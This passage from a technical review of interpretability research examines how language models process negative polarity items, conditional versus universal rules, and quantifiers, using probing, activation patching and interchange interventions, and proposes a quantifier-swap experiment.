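The second row shows that the probes weren't just detecting that "any" was likely to come next. In the last row, the networks extended the pattern to settings where it never appeared in training. Both results support a shared signal, but that signal is clearly weaker for "every" than for "no".

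The probe for all nine kinds also pointed in nearly the same direction as the weights that the network uses to predict "any" and "ever". When Jumelet and colleagues ranked 50,000 words by this similarity, 11 negative polarity items had a median rank of 9. With a probe trained only on the quantifier pairs, their median rank was 206. This similarity connects the probe to the network's output more closely than accuracy alone could, but they didn't change any activations to test the connection.

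The networks may have learned which inferences are safe, or some other property shared by the settings that allow "ever". "Every" could help distinguish these possibilities because its first position allows "ever", as in "Every senator who has ever voted", but its second doesn't, so "Every senator has ever voted" is ungrammatical. A signal that tracks monotonicity should differ between the two positions, while a detector for the word "every" would give the same output in both. Pairs that replace "every" with "some" don't test this.

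Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about transformers. They used activation patching to find the heads and MLPs that influence whether Pythia and Gemma 3 predict "any" and "ever" in eight kinds of sentence. One pair of sentences begins "These are all of the students who showed" and "These are some of the students who showed", and "any" can come next only in the version with "all".

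For comparison, Kumon and Yanaka studied sentences with a gap, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" stands for the missing object. In Pythia-1B, the same few heads in the middle layers mattered for all seven kinds of gap sentence. The components that mattered for "any" and "ever" varied with the kind of sentence. For example, some of the relevant attention was in earlier layers after "No" than in other sentences, and the model relied most on different heads and MLPs for sentences with "if" and sentences with superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that these models have no single licensing mechanism such as monotonicity would provide. They also found that DAS results fluctuated when the vocabulary changed, while patching results were consistent.

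Both studies may be right about what they measured, because probes can find a shared signal in the activations even if different heads produce it. Transformers may also differ from LSTMs. To test whether the signal is shared, a researcher could learn a direction from sentences with "no", add it to the activations for a different kind of sentence with "some", and check whether "any" becomes more likely.

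### "If" rules and "all" rules

"All tall people are round" and "If someone is tall, they are round" have the same truth conditions on Frege's definition of "all". *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that models process the two kinds of rule very differently. The researchers studied GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. Each model read a few facts and rules and answered a question with "True", "False" or "Unknown". Accuracy was only 27 to 45 per cent at first, so the researchers fine-tuned the models on the task, which raised it to 93 to 96 per cent.

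They then replaced the activation at the last word of a rule. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the activation at "happy" with one from "great" in another prompt, and asked "Is Dave great?" In "All blue things are nice", they replaced "nice" with "great" and asked "Are all blue things great?" A case counted towards IIA if the model answered as though the rule contained the new word. The figures below are approximate:

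| Model | "If": IIA in the first layer | "If": layer where IIA becomes low | "All": lowest IIA in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50% | 6 | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 30% | 4 | 40% |
| Gemma | 25% | 7 | 40% |

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the models finish processing the end of an "if" rule in early layers, but return to the end of an "all" rule in every layer.

The architecture suggests a simpler explanation of the high floor for "all". Patching an earlier word after the last layer can't affect the answer, so IIA there is the share of cases in which the unaltered model already gives the expected answer. This share is at least about 40 per cent for "all" and about 5 per cent for "if" in GPT-2. The high floor therefore comes from a higher baseline and doesn't show that later layers still use the predicate. With three possible answers, guessing would match the expected one about a third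 of the time.

In DeepSeek and Gemma, IIA for "all" was the same in every layer. If the last layer is the baseline, the patch had no net effect in any layer. That is nearly the opposite of returning to the predicate repeatedly. The "if" results make more sense, because IIA starts well above its final level. They suggest that information about the new word moves out of its original position in the first few layers, which is common for any word that matters to an answer.

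The experiment also replaces "happy" or "nice" but never "if" or "all", so it can show when the model uses the predicate but not how it interprets the rule. The two questions also differ, since "Is Dave great?" requires the model to apply a rule to an individual, whereas "Are all blue things great?" requires it to repeat one. A fairer comparison would present the same rule in both wordings, use the same question about an individual, and report how often the unpatched model already gives the expected answer. The researchers call their interpretation speculative and say that the effects may come from general processing of syntax. They propose intervening on entire rules instead, for example by replacing "if" with "if and only if".

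In another test, they replaced one layer's activations with those of a different layer. This generally did less damage with "all" than with "if". They suggest that conditionals may be harder for the models. It is also possible that the models relied less on the text to answer the "all" questions.

### Swapping one quantifier for another

Quantification appears to be the least studied of these operators. In a rare recent case, Kumon and Yanaka swapped "all" and "some" inside a language model using sentences about students, but the outcome was a grammatical choice rather than an inference. Al Mofael and colleagues leave combinations of negation and quantifiers to future work. Research on syllogisms always involves quantifiers, but the syllogism circuit in GPT-2 selects between terms, and newer studies mostly look for the verdict on an argument rather than the contribution of "all" or "some".

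A suitable experiment would resemble the interchange tests for "and" and "or". With invented words, the quantifier alone can determine the answer. If Fep is a wug, then "All wugs are daxes" means that Fep is a dax, "No wugs are daxes" means that Fep isn't one, and "Some wugs are daxes" leaves the question open. A researcher could take activations from a prompt with a different quantifier and a different fact:

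| Prompt | Rule | Fact | Is Fep a dax? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | All wugs are daxes. | Fep is a wug. | yes |
| Source | No wugs are daxes. | Fep is a blick. | unknown |
| Base after the swap, if the patch carries the quantifier | No wugs are daxes. | Fep is a wug. | no |
| Base after the swap, if the patch carries the answer | All wugs are daxes. | Fep is a wug. | unknown |

If the patch carried neither, the answer would stay "yes", so each possibility would give a different answer. To test "some", the source could be "Some wugs are daxes. Fep is a dax." The answer to both prompts would then be "yes" before patching, and only a patch that carried the quantifier should change the answer to "unknown".
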